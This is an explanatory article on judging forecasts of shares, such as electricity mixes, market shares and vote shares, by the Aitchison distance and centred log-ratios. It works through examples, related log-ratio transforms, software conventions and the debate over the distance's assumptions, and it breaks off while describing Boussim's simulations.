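# Judging forecasts of shares with the Aitchison distance and the centred log-ratio

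## Forecasts of shares and the trouble with percentage points

The Aitchison distance, named after the statistician John Aitchison, measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It compares the ratios between shares within each set, such as 25 to 1 for shares of 50% and 2%, while more familiar measures compare the shares themselves. Forecasters use it to score predictions of electricity mixes, market shares, vote shares and other quantities that add up to 100%. It is calculated using the centred log-ratio, which replaces each share with the logarithm of its ratio to the geometric mean of all the shares. Whether it is a sensible way to score a forecast depends on how errors in shares behave and what the forecast is for.

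### Compositions, closure and loss

A composition is a set of positive shares of one whole, adding up to 1 or 100%. Its categories are called parts, and D is the number of parts. Examples include a country's electricity generation by source, the market shares of all the brands of coffee, and the vote shares of all the parties in an election. Brunsdon (1987), in *Time Series Analysis of Compositional Data*, gives the example of household budgets split into food, housing and clothing. The word comes from geology, where a soil sample's composition is its shares of silt, sand and clay. Koehler, Snyder and colleagues (2010), in *Forecasting Compositional Time Series with Exponential Smoothing Methods*, mention the share of home loans with adjustable rates, the share of jobs in manufacturing, and the share of an election betting market that backs a given candidate.

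Shares usually start life as amounts. Closure turns amounts into shares by dividing each one by their sum:

share of part i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

where z₁ to z_D are the amounts. A country that generates 250 terawatt-hours from gas, 150 from nuclear, 90 from wind and 10 from solar has a total of 500, and closure gives the composition (50, 30, 18, 2)%.

That step removes the total. *Lecture Notes on Compositional Data Analysis* (Pawlowsky-Glahn, Egozcue and Tolosana-Delgado, 2011) defines a composition as having parts that "carry only relative information". Aitchison, in *Compositional Data Analysis*, gives the example of a garden planter of water, soil and seed. In the evening the three make up 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of a sample, and by morning 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Rain could have changed the amounts from 18, 12 and 6 kilos to 36, 12 and 6, or wind could have blown away half the soil and seed,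 leaving 18, 6 and 3. Both changes produce the same shares. Likewise, a forecaster can get a country's electricity mix exactly right but its total demand wrong by a third, and no score computed from the shares alone will reflect the error. If the total matters, it has to be forecast and scored separately.

A point forecast is a single composition with no probability distribution around it. To judge one, an evaluator needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the forecast was given the outcome; lower is better. The two most obvious losses both work in percentage points. The total absolute error adds up the misses, ignoring their signs. The sum of squared errors squares each miss before adding, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

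### How errors in shares behave

Take the error in each part as the forecast minus the outcome. The forecast adds up to 100 and so does the outcome, so the errors across the parts must add up to zero:

(f₁ − y₁) + (f₂ − y₂) + … + (f_D − y_D) = 100 − 100 = 0

Here f is the forecast share and y the actual one. Because both sets of shares add up to 100%, the signed errors across the parts always average zero, however bad the forecast, so this average cannot measure bias. To find out whether a forecaster habitually overstates wind, an evaluator has to average the wind errors over many dates. Half of the total absolute error is the share of the whole that the forecaster put in the wrong part, since every point too many in one part is a point too few in another.

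Closure can spread an error in one part to the others. Suppose a forecaster predicts each source separately and arrives at 50, 30, 18 and 6, when the outcome is (50, 30, 18, 2)%. Only the solar figure is wrong. But the four numbers add up to 104, so closure turns them into roughly (48.1, 28.8, 17.3, 5.8)%. Now all four parts have an error in percentage points, although the ratios among gas, nuclear and wind are still exactly right.

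Real forecasts show the same pattern. Brunsdon and Smith (1998), in *The Time Series Analysis of Compositional Data*, divided the Australian population covered by the labour force survey into people who were employed, unemployed or outside the labour force, and forecast the three shares for months after January 1991. For April they forecast 58.269%, 5.675% and 36.056%, and the survey gave 57.619%, 6.366% and 36.015%. The errors are +0.650, −0.691 and +0.041 percentage points, which sum to zero. The errors for employment and unemployment are nearly the same size in points, but the first is about 1% of the actual share and the second about 11%. Someone interested in unemployment would not treat them as equal, though a labour ministry interested in the number of people might, because each is a little under 0.7% of the same population.

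Shares must also lie between 0% and 100%. A forecaster who applies an ordinary forecasting method to each share separately can end up with a negative share or one above 100%, as Koehler, Snyder and colleagues point out in *State Space Models for Market-Share Time Series*, and as *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) also notes. The limits affect scoring too, because a forecaster can understate a 2% share by at most 2 points but overstate it by up to 98. Leaving out a tiny part therefore adds little to the error in percentage points. Against the outcome (50, 30, 18, 2)%, a forecast of (51, 31, 18, 0)% has a total absolute error of only 4 points, although it predicts no solar power.

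An error in percentage points also doesn't show how large the miss is relative to the share. Forecasting 52% for a part that turns out to be 50% and forecasting 4% for a part that turns out to be 2% are both two-point errors, but the first forecast is too high by one twenty-fifth of the actual share, while the second is twice the actual share.

### Two forecasts that tie

The electricity mix above is the running example, with invented numbers. The outcome is (50, 30, 18, 2)%. Forecast A is (46, 32, 18, 4)% and forecast B is (54, 28, 16, 2)%.

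| Part | Outcome (%) | Forecast A (%) | Error of A (points) | Forecast B (%) | Error of B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 50 | 46 | −4 | 54 | +4 |
| Nuclear | 30 | 32 | +2 | 28 | −2 |
| Wind | 18 | 18 | 0 | 16 | −2 |
| Solar | 2 | 4 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total absolute error | | | 8 | | 8 |
| Sum of squared errors | | | 24 | | 24 |

Ignoring signs, A's errors are 4, 2, 0 and 2 points and B's are 4, 2, 2 and 0, the same four numbers in a different order. Both therefore have a largest error of 4 points and an average absolute error of 2. Any loss that depends only on the sizes of the errors in points, and treats all parts alike, gives A and B the same score.

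Yet the forecasts differ in how they treat wind and solar. A puts gas four points too low and nuclear two points too high, and B does the reverse. They are about equally wrong on the ratio of gas to nuclear, which was 1.67, compared with 1.44 in A and 1.93 in B. B takes the remaining two points from wind, so its wind forecast is a ninth too low. A adds them to solar, so its solar forecast is twice the actual share. Gas produced 25 times as much electricity as solar, compared with 11.5 times under A and 27 times under B.

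Which forecast is better? It depends on whether the user cares about points or about ratios.

Suppose the country generates 100 terawatt-hours a year and the user has to arrange the supply. One percentage point is then one terawatt-hour, and both forecasters put four terawatt-hours on the wrong source. If a misplaced terawatt-hour matters equally for every source, A and B are equally good and should tie. Some users of election forecasts are in the same position. In a parliament that allots 100 seats strictly in proportion to votes, a point is one seat for a party of any size.

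Now suppose the user follows the growth of solar power, and solar's share a few years earlier was 1%. The share has since doubled once, to 2%, but A forecast 4%, which would have been two doublings. An equipment supplier who relied on A would have planned for a market twice the actual size. For this user, A is a much worse forecast than B, and its Aitchison distance is also larger, at about 0.61 compared with 0.15 for B.

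Boussim (2026), in *Compositional Synthetic Controls*, gives a similar example that doesn't involve a forecast. Three regions divide their output among services, industry and agriculture. The first has (82.5, 15, 2.5)%, the second (72.5, 25, 2.5)% and the third (92.5, 5, 2.5)%. In percentage points, the second and third are equally far from the first. But services are 5.5 times the size of industry in the first region, 2.9 times in the second and 18.5 times in the third. Boussim concludes that the second region is the closer match, because ratios describe the relevant economic structure. The conclusion depends on that premise, and a reader who wants to know how much output would have to change sector to make the first region match either of the others has no reason to accept it, since the answer is ten points for both.

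The choice between percentage points and log-ratios can change a published conclusion. Boussim also studied school funding in New York after the state cut its aid to schools in 2010–11, comparing New York with a weighted mix of other states whose funding shares had moved like New York's before the cut. State and local money each made up about 46% of New York's school revenue and federal money about 7%, so a match in squared points is mostly a match on the two big shares. Matching in points gave a p-value of 0.14 (the probability of so large a gap between New York and the mix if the cut had no effect), while matching in log-ratios gave 0.04. Only the second result is significant at the usual 5% level.

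### Where the ratio view came from

Suspicion of ordinary statistics on shares goes back to Karl Pearson, who in 1897 described what he called spurious correlation. Two unrelated measurements tend to rise and fall together once both are divided by the same third one. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with bones. If you measure three bones of the skeleton, group the measurements in threes at random, and divide two of them by the third, the quotients will still have a positive correlation, probably approaching 0.5. This happens because a long third bone makes both quotients small. When all three lengths vary to the same relative degree, half of the variation in each quotient comes from the shared denominator, which gives a correlation of about 0.5.

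Shares of a whole have a further source of distortion, because their denominator is the sum of the parts. In 1960 the geologist Felix Chayes showed how this pushes correlations between parts downwards. Brunsdon explains that each row of a composition's covariance matrix, the table of how the parts vary together, must sum to zero. A part's covariance with itself is positive, so its covariance with at least one other part must be negative.

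In the 1980s John Aitchison turned these warnings into a method. He argued that if a composition carries only relative information, every statement about it can be expressed in ratios of its parts, and that logarithms make ratios easy to handle. He read the founding paper, "The statistical analysis of compositional data", to the Royal Statistical Society in 1982 and published a book in 1986. In *40 years after Aitchison's article "The statistical analysis of compositional data"*, Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues (2023) counted no more than ten citations of the paper in any year up to 2007 but over 350 in 2021, out of nearly 1,800 in total.

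Forecasters were among the early users of Aitchison's log-ratios. In the late 1970s the statistician T. M. F. Smith and colleagues fitted separate time-series models to the Conservative share, the Labour share and the gap between them in British opinion polls. Brunsdon and Smith recall that nothing in those models kept a share between 0 and 1, and that the real interest was in the whole set of voting intentions. With Aitchison's method, the forecaster picks one part as a reference, takes the logarithm of every other share divided by the reference share, and forecasts those D − 1 numbers with standard methods. Converting back always gives positive shares that add up to 1, and the choice of reference does not affect the result. Brunsdon applied this method to the Gallup and National Opinion Poll series in 1987, and the 1998 article applied it to the Australian labour force. For market shares,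 Snyder, Ord and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting compositional time series*, combined log-ratios with exponential smoothing, which weights recent observations most heavily, and illustrated the method on the American car market from 1961 to 2013. Their method can also handle brands that enter late or drop out.

How to score a forecast is a separate decision from how to make one, so a forecaster can model log-ratios and still report errors in percentage points. Recent papers often report both errors in points and a score based on the Aitchison distance. Katz and Maierhofer (2025), in *Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix*, score forecasts of a seven-part mix in share points and by the Aitchison distance divided by the square root of seven. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) reports the Aitchison distance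 of the point forecast and the mean absolute error of the shares.

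## Calculating the Aitchison distance step by step

The calculation that gives Aitchison distances of 0.61 for forecast A and 0.15 for forecast B fits in one row of a spreadsheet.

### From shares to a distance

Write f for the forecast and y for the outcome.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each share in the forecast.
2. Subtract the average of those logarithms from each of them. The results are the forecast's centred log-ratios, or clr values.
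3. Do the same for the outcome.
4. Subtract the outcome's clr values from the forecast's, part by part.
5. Square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

In symbols:

clr(x)ᵢ = ln xᵢ − (ln x₁ + … + ln x_D) / D

d(f, y) = √[ (clr(f)₁ − clr(y)₁)² + … + (clr(f)_D − clr(y)_D)² ]

The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so step 2 is the same as dividing each share by the geometric mean and then taking the logarithm. (This average is across the parts of one mix, whereas the average that determines which forecast the distance rewards is across possible outcomes.) For the outcome (50, 30, 18, 2)%, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 50 × 30 × 18 × 2, or 15.24%. Gas is 3.28 times that, so its clr value is 1.19, and solar is 0.13 times that, so its clr value is −2.03. Clr values are positive for parts above the geometric mean and negative for parts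 below it, and they always add up to zero across a composition.

The distance is the same whether the inputs are percentages, fractions or terawatt-hours, because multiplying all the parts by the same number adds the same constant to every logarithm, and step 2 removes that constant. For the same reason, a forecast that adds up to 104 has the same distance before and after closure. Every share must be positive, because zero has no logarithm.

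The natural logarithms of 50, 30, 18 and 2 are 3.912, 3.401, 2.890 and 0.693, and their average is 2.724. Subtracting the average from each gives the outcome's clr values, and the table shows the rest of the calculation for both forecasts. The figures are rounded only at the end, so some don't add up exactly.

| Part | Outcome clr | A clr | Difference | Squared | B clr | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
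| Gas | 1.188 | 0.936 | −0.252 | 0.0635 | 1.292 | 0.104 | 0.0109 |
| Nuclear | 0.677 | 0.573 | −0.104 | 0.0108 | 0.635 | −0.042 | 0.0017 |
| Wind | 0.166 | −0.002 | −0.169 | 0.0284 | 0.076 | −0.090 | 0.0082 |
| Solar | −2.031 | −1.506 | 0.525 | 0.2752 | −2.004 | 0.027 | 0.0008 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3779 | 0 | 0 | 0.0215 |
| Distance | | | | 0.615 | | | 0.147 |

Solar produces 2% of the electricity but accounts for 73% of A's squared distance. B has the right solar share, and its squared distance is much smaller. About half of that distance comes from gas and most of the rest from wind.

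These contributions need careful interpretation because a clr value describes a part relative to the whole mix. A's wind forecast is exactly right at 18%, yet wind contributes 0.028 because doubling solar raises the geometric mean from 15.24% to 18.04%, which lowers wind relative to it. Greenacre (2021), in *Compositional data analysis — linear algebra, visualization and interpretation*, goes further and treats clr values as a shortcut for analysing ratios between pairs of parts, not as meaningful measures of single parts.

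A quicker way to calculate the same distance is to divide each forecast share by the actual share, take the logarithms of these ratios (the log errors), subtract their average, and then square, add and take the square root. The Aitchison distance is therefore √D times the standard deviation of the log errors (the version that divides by D), so it is zero when all the log errors are equal. For A the four ratios are 0.92, 1.07, 1 and 2.

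### The same distance from pairs of parts

The other common formula leaves out the geometric mean and compares every ratio between two parts:

d(f, y)² = (1/D) × the sum, over all pairs of parts i and j, of [ln(fᵢ/fⱼ) − ln(yᵢ/yⱼ)]²

*The Aitchison geometry of the simplex* (Pawlowsky-Glahn and Egozcue, 2007) gives this form. D parts make D(D − 1)/2 pairs, so the electricity mix has six.

| Pair | Ratio in outcome | Ratio in A | Squared log difference | Ratio in B | Squared log difference |
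|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas / nuclear | 1.67 | 1.44 | 0.0219 | 1.93 | 0.0213 |
| Gas / wind | 2.78 | 2.56 | 0.0070 | 3.38 | 0.0379 |
| Gas / solar | 25 | 11.5 | 0.6030 | 27 | 0.0059 |
| Nuclear / wind | 1.67 | 1.78 | 0.0042 | 1.75 | 0.0024 |
| Nuclear / solar | 15 | 8 | 0.3951 | 14 | 0.0048 |
| Wind / solar | 9 | 4.5 | 0.4805 | 8 | 0.0139 |
| Sum | | | 1.5116 | | 0.0862 |
| Sum divided by 4 | | | 0.3779 | | 0.0215 |

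The last row matches the sums of squares in the clr table. The three pairs that include solar make up 98% of A's total. This figure is a better guide to where A went wrong than the 73% in the clr table, where some of solar's error appears under wind.

To see why the two formulas always agree, let eᵢ be the difference between the forecast's clr value and the outcome's for part i. When one log-ratio is subtracted from another the geometric means cancel, so the term for parts i and j is eᵢ − eⱼ. Squaring it and adding over every i and every j gives

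Σᵢ Σⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)² = D Σ eᵢ² + D Σ eⱼ² − 2 (Σ eᵢ)(Σ eⱼ) = 2D Σ eᵢ²

The product at the end is zero because the differences add up to zero. The double sum counts every pair twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i), so dividing it by 2D gives the squared distance. If the sum counts each pair only once, the divisor is D. Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues use the double sum with 1/(2D), and so does *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025).

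*GeoCoDA* (2023), a guide for geochemists, describes each clr value as the average of that part's log-ratios to all the parts, itself included. For gas, the ratios are 1, 1.67, 2.78 and 25. Their logarithms are 0, 0.51, 1.02 and 3.22, which average to a clr value of 1.19.

### How large is 0.61?

An Aitchison distance has no units and no upper limit, so a newcomer can't tell whether 0.61 is large. It helps to imagine a forecast with a single mistake. Suppose one part is too large by a factor k relative to all the others, and the ratios among the others are right. Then

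d = ln(k) × √((D − 1)/D)

The wrong part has a log error of ln(k) and the other D − 1 parts have none, so the average is ln(k)/D. Subtracting it leaves ln(k) × (D − 1)/D for the wrong part and −ln(k)/D for each of the others. The squares add up to ln(k)² × (D − 1)/D.

| Factor k | 2 parts | 4 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
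| 2 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.99 | 2.18 |

Doubling or halving one part of four gives a distance of 0.60. A's distance of 0.61 fits a forecast with twice the actual solar share and small errors elsewhere. Solving the rule for k gives k = exp(d × √(D/(D − 1))). B's distance of 0.147 corresponds to one part being wrong by a factor of 1.18, although B's errors are spread over gas, nuclear and wind.

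The size of the part doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling solar relative to the other sources gives (49.0, 29.4, 17.6, 3.9)%, with a total absolute error of 3.8 points. Doubling gas relative to the others gives (66.7, 20, 12, 1.3)%, with a total absolute error of 33.3 points. Both forecasts have an Aitchison distance of 0.60. The measure is unsuitable for anyone who finds that unacceptable.

Most forecasts are wrong in several parts, and the largest error isn't always in the part under discussion. Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues compare a change from (5, 65, 30)% to (10, 60, 30)% with a change from (50, 20, 30)% to (55, 15, 30)%. They point out that the first part doubles in one case and rises by 10% in the other, although both changes move five percentage points from the second part to the first. The Aitchison distances are 0.60 and 0.28. The distance in the second case is well above what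 a 10% error in the first part alone would give, because the second part also loses a quarter of its share.

The distance also depends on the number of parts. If m of the D parts are too large by a factor k relative to the rest, the distance is ln(k) × √(m(D − m)/D). If a forecaster overstates half of the parts by 10% relative to the other half, the distance is 0.15 with ten parts and 0.30 with forty, even though each part has the same relative error. Distances are therefore comparable only between forecasts with the same number of parts, and preferably the same list of parts.

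### Adding and scaling compositions

The formula is an ordinary straight-line distance. This works because two operations on compositions, which Aitchison called perturbation and powering, behave like addition and multiplication.

Perturbing one composition by another means multiplying them part by part and closing the result. The ratios of forecast A to the outcome are 0.92, 1.07, 1 and 2, which close to (18.4, 21.4, 20.1, 40.1)%. Perturbing the outcome by this composition produces A, so the composition is A's error. A perfect forecast has the error (25, 25, 25, 25)%, because perturbing by equal shares, like adding zero, changes nothing. The Aitchison distance is how far the error composition lies from equal shares.

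Perturbing the forecast and the outcome by the same composition leaves the distance between them unchanged. Suppose a megawatt-hour sells for 80 euros if it comes from gas, 60 from nuclear, 50 from wind and 40 from solar, and a user wants shares of revenue. Multiplying each share by its price and rescaling to 100% turns the outcome into (59.0, 26.5, 13.3, 1.2)%. The same conversion changes the total absolute errors of A and B from 8 points each to 7.5 and 7.6, so A now scores slightly better. The Aitchison distances remain 0.61 for A and 0.15 for B, whatever the prices.

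Powering raises each share to the same power and rescales the results to sum to 100%. With a power of one half, the outcome becomes (38.8, 30.1, 23.3, 7.8)%, which is closer to equal shares. A power of zero gives exactly equal shares, and a power of minus one inverts every ratio between shares.

The clr values of a perturbed composition are the sums of the two compositions' clr values, and powering by a multiplies every clr value by a. *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) describes the clr as an exact correspondence between compositions and the vectors whose coordinates add up to zero. Exponentiating the clr values and dividing by their sum recovers the composition. For the outcome, the exponentials are 3.28, 1.97, 1.18 and 0.13, which give back 50%, 30%, 18% and 2%. For compositions of three parts, the clr values lie on a plane through the origin of three-dimensional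 space. Equal shares sit at the origin, and the Aitchison distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between points on that plane.

Because the D clr values sum to zero, only D − 1 of them can vary freely, and their covariance matrix therefore has no inverse. This is a problem for modellers, and Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues warn that some statistical software can't handle it. Scoring isn't affected because it doesn't need the inverse.

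### Additive and isometric log-ratios

Many forecasting papers use other log-ratios, and it is easy to calculate the wrong distance from them.

Brunsdon applied the additive log-ratio (alr) to the opinion polls, with one part as the reference for all the others. The clr uses the geometric mean instead, as Hentschel and Engelke (2026) explain in *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis*. The alr yields D − 1 numbers that are easy to interpret, and it suits modelling. But the straight-line distance between two sets of alr values isn't the Aitchison distance, and it depends on which part is the reference.

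| Distance calculated from | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| alr, gas as reference | 0.79 | 0.26 | 3.1 |
| alr, nuclear as reference | 0.65 | 0.17 | 3.8 |
| alr, wind as reference | 0.70 | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| alr, solar as reference | 1.22 | 0.16 | 7.8 |
| clr | 0.61 | 0.15 | 4.2 |

The reference part appears in every alr value, so an error in it counts D − 1 times. With four parts, doubling the reference relative to the others gives an alr distance of 1.20, while doubling any other part gives 0.69. If one forecaster doubles solar and another doubles gas, they tie in Aitchison distance, but the alr distance ranks the one who doubled the reference part lower, so changing the reference from solar to gas reverses the ranking. Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues say that distances calculated from alr values are frequent in applied sciences and should be avoided. Zhang and colleagues (2026),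 in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*, add that an outlier in the reference can distort all the ratios. They consider the alr useful when there is a clear and stable reference.

The isometric log-ratio (ilr), which Egozcue and colleagues introduced in 2003, also yields D − 1 numbers, and its straight-line distance equals the Aitchison distance exactly. One way to construct it is to split the parts into two groups, then split each group again until every part stands alone. Each split gives one number, called a balance:

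balance = √(r × s / (r + s)) × ln(geometric mean of the first group / geometric mean of the second group)

where r and s are the numbers of parts in the two groups. For the electricity mix, one could split gas and nuclear from wind and solar, then gas from nuclear, then wind from solar. The outcome's balances are (1.865, 0.361, 1.554) and A's are (1.509, 0.257, 1.064). The differences are −0.356, −0.105 and −0.490, and their squares add up to 0.378, as before. About 64% of A's squared distance therefore comes from the split between wind and solar, 34% from the split between the two groups, and 3% from the split between gas and nuclear.

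That breakdown helps diagnose errors, but a balance compares geometric means, not totals. Gas and nuclear together produced 4 times as much as wind and solar, and A's forecast implies 3.5 times, which is 11% lower. The ratio of the geometric means is 30% lower, because A's forecast doubles solar, which sharply raises the geometric mean of wind and solar. *GeoCoDA* recommends ratios of sums as much easier to interpret, though they don't add up to the Aitchison distance as balances do.

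There are many possible ilr transformations. *GeoCoDA* counts over two million ways of making just the first split of 22 parts. All of them give the same distance, because each set of ilr coordinates is a rotation of any other (possibly with a reflection). *Soil Texture Prediction with Bayesian Generalized Additive Models for Spatial Compositional Data* (2025) relies on this when it uses the default ilr of a package for the statistical language R. Although the choice doesn't affect the score, it can affect a forecasting model. The model in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* lets each ilr coordinate evolve separately, so changing the ilr changes which movements are assumed to be independent.

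### Conventions and software

Published distances don't always use the same scale.

| Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the summed squared clr differences | 0.615 | 0.147 |
| The same, divided by √D | 0.307 | 0.073 |
| Double sum over all i and j, divided by D instead of 2D | 0.869 | 0.208 |

Greenacre divides the distance by √D, as do Katz and Maierhofer in their article on the American renewable-energy mix, where they call the result the Aitchison root-mean-square error. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models*, which Katz wrote alone, does not divide. Dividing gives the standard deviation of the log errors, which doesn't grow automatically with the number of parts, but it also makes errors look smaller. In the renewable-energy article, the Dirichlet model's point error stays within 0.02 of a rival model's at horizons beyond eight months. With seven parts, a difference of 0.02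 is 0.05 before dividing, about the distance produced by a 6% error in one part.

*Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (Yamada, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints the double sum with 1/D. This makes distances larger by a factor of √2, which is inconsistent with the paper's statement that the clr preserves distance. Code written from the printed formula would give 0.87 for A.

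These differences don't change how forecasters rank on the same parts, provided the same formula applies to everyone, but they matter when comparing a new result with a published one. Using base-10 logarithms can also cause a mismatch, since it shrinks every distance by a factor of 2.3. Greenacre's preferred weighted version is a different measure that can change a ranking, because it gives each part its own weight, by default the part's average share in the data.

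The distance between (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/3) can be used to check which convention the software follows. It should be 0.490. A result of 0.347 means that the software divides by √D, and 0.693 means that it uses the formula whose result is too large by a factor of √2.

The function aDist in the R package robCompositions calculates the Aitchison distance between two compositions. If it is given two tables with one composition per row, it returns the sum of the row-by-row distances, not their average, according to its documentation, *Aitchison distance*, by Templ and Meindl. A forecaster with an average distance of 0.15 over 24 months would therefore score 3.6, and an equally accurate forecaster who skipped half of the months would appear twice as good. The R package compositions calculates log-ratios, including the ilr, and Greenacre's package easyCODA handles weighted log-ratio analysis.

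No package is needed. In R, `r <- log(f/y); sqrt(sum((r - mean(r))^2))` gives the distance. In Excel, DEVSQ adds up squared deviations from the average, so with the forecast in A1:A4 and the outcome in B1:B4, the formula is `=SQRT(DEVSQ(LN(A1:A4/B1:B4)))`. Older versions of Excel need Ctrl+Shift+Enter to treat it as an array formula.

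## What the distance assumes about shares, and the objections

Forecasts A and B tie in percentage points, but by Aitchison distance B is about four times as close to the outcome. Accepting the Aitchison ranking means accepting some assumptions about what counts as an error in a set of shares. Aitchison set out these assumptions in 1992 as criteria that any distance between compositions should meet, and statisticians still argue about them.

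### What the distance ignores

Tsagris, Stewart and Alenazi (2026), in *A Jensen-Shannon divergence based k-NN algorithm for missing value imputation*, list three criteria for a distance between compositions. It should not depend on the totals (scale invariance), change when both compositions are multiplied part by part by the same factors (perturbation invariance), or grow when parts are left out (subcompositional dominance). Aitchison also requires that the order of the parts not matter, and calls these properties logically necessary for a meaningful analysis.

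The proofs are short if they start from the log errors, rᵢ = ln(fᵢ/yᵢ). The squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations of the log errors from their average, so adding the same constant to every log error doesn't change the distance.

An error in the total multiplies every part by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the distance. The total can still help predict the shares. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022) point out in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* that adult fish can have different proportions from young fish of the same species.

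The Aitchison distance doesn't depend on the order of the parts, because it is calculated from a sum, which is the same in any order. This suits fuels and political parties, but is a drawback when the parts have a natural order. Suppose four income bands each contain 25% of households. Forecasts of (35, 15, 25, 25)% and (35, 25, 25, 15)% both have an Aitchison distance of 0.61, although the first misplaces ten points by one band and the second by three. The total absolute error has the same drawback, and is 20 points for both.

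Multiplying a part's forecast and outcome by the same factor does not change their ratio fᵢ/yᵢ, even if the factor differs between parts. Rescaling the forecast and the outcome so that each sums to one then adds the same constant to every log error, and centring removes it. This is why converting the electricity mix into shares of revenue did not change the distances.

Because the distance is indifferent to order and to common factors, a forecast that doubles gas relative to the other sources must be as far from the outcome as one that doubles solar. Some set of common factors turns the outcome into equal shares without changing the distance. Once the shares are equal, only their places in the list distinguish the originally large parts from the small ones, and place doesn't matter. Anyone who finds the result absurd has to reject at least one of the two properties, most obviously indifference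 to common factors.

### Leaving parts out

Subcompositional dominance can be proved by removing some parts and first measuring the remaining log errors from the old average. The sum of squared deviations can't grow, because it has only lost terms. Measuring the remaining errors from their own average instead can't increase the sum either, because the sum of squared deviations is smallest around the average.

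Without solar, A's distance falls from 0.615 to 0.105 and B's from 0.147 to 0.143, so A is now the better forecast. This is consistent with the proof, because dominance limits each distance separately and doesn't preserve the ranking.

Errors in percentage points don't have this property. Suppose two parties win 2% and 1% of the vote, and a forecaster predicts 1% and 2% but gets every other party exactly right. The total absolute error is 2 points. If we consider only these two parties and rescale their shares to sum to 100%, the outcome is (66.7, 33.3)%, the forecast is (33.3, 66.7)%, and the total absolute error is 66.7 points. The Aitchison distance is 0.98 in both cases.

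Whether dominance holds also depends on the scaling convention. With division by √D, B's score rises from 0.073 on four parts to 0.083 on three when solar is removed, which violates dominance. Greenacre and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because averages can be compared across studies with different numbers of parts. They conclude that dominance is unnecessary as a general requirement and should depend on the research question.

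### Shares that result from choices

The best argument for ratios comes from a theory of how some shares arise. Suppose that many people each pick one of D options, such as parties or brands of coffee, and that option k has an attractiveness Vₖ, which might reflect its price, quality or reputation. Under the multinomial-choice rule, which Boussim takes from the economist Daniel McFadden, the share of people picking option k is

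share of k = exp(Vₖ) / (exp(V₁) + … + exp(V_D))

Taking logarithms gives

ln(share of k) = Vₖ − ln(exp(V₁) + … + exp(V_D))

The last term is the same for every option, so it disappears when the average logarithm is subtracted:

clrₖ = Vₖ − (V₁ + … + V_D) / D

The clr value is therefore the option's attractiveness compared with the average option. Adding 1 to every V would not change the shares, so we can learn only relative attractiveness from them. If the electricity mix came from such a rule, gas would be 1.19 above the average source and solar 2.03 below it. The Aitchison distance would measure how wrong the forecaster was about the relative attractiveness of the four sources.

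Suppose a campaign raises one party's attractiveness by 0.5. Its odds against each rival rise by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65. A party that would have won 2% gets 3.3%, and a party that would have won 40% gets 52.4%. A forecaster who overlooked the campaign and got everything else right would be 1.3 points too low in the first case and 12.4 in the second. With four parties, the Aitchison distance is 0.43 in both cases. If the aim is to find out who understands voters, equal scores make sense because the mistake is the same in both cases.

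The choice rule also gives a reason to want a distance that common factors don't change. If a tax lowers the attractiveness of one brand by the same amount in every region, it multiplies that brand's odds by the same factor everywhere. The Aitchison distance between any two regions therefore stays the same, while the distance in percentage points usually changes.

The strength of this argument depends on whether people choose in that way. Under the rule, the ratio between two options doesn't depend on which other options exist, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new left-wing party would therefore take votes from all existing parties in proportion to their size, but in practice it would probably take proportionally more from the left. Firth and Sammut (2023), in *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement*, say that this property may or may not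 be desirable. Where it is unrealistic, they suggest a hierarchy of choices, such as left or right first and then a party within that side.

Some shares don't come from choices. Solar generation depends on installed capacity and sunshine, so a V for solar is little more than another way of writing its share. Boussim makes a similar concession about school revenue, where attractiveness has to stand for political preferences, legal rules and the costs of raising money. Boussim also says that a claim about actual preferences would need data on individual choices.

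Even where the rule correctly describes what moves the shares, it doesn't measure the consequences of an error. The 12.4-point miss could mean a different majority in parliament, while the 1.3-point miss might not change any seats.

### Boussim's study of counterfactuals

Boussim studies counterfactuals, not forecasts. The weighted mix of other states that stood in for New York is an example of synthetic control, a method for estimating what would have happened without a policy. The states in the mix are called donors, and their weights are chosen so that the mix closely follows the affected state before the policy. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

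When the outcome is a set of shares, the researcher has to choose how to measure closeness. The raw-share method minimises squared differences in shares and takes an arithmetic average of the donors. The log-ratio method minimises squared Aitchison distances and averages the donors' clr values, which gives a closed geometric mean. Both produce effects that add up to zero across the parts. Boussim gives three reasons for using the log-ratio method: ratios describe relative allocation, common changes in the odds cancel exactly, and under the choice rule the method selects donors with similar relative attractiveness.

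Boussim also objects that the model suited to raw shares, in which a few underlying factors add to or subtract from each share, can produce negative shares. This is a criticism of the model more than of the method, because Boussim acknowledges that a weighted average of donors with positive weights that add up to 1 can't be negative.

The simulations test both methods on data where the right answer is known. Each simulation has ten units and three shares, with sixteen periods before the policy and ten after it. The affected unit's underlying factors are a mixture of four donors' factors, with noise added to every unit. Boussim generated the shares in three ways, each with and without a common shock to every unit's log-ratios, and ran each of the six settings 200 times.

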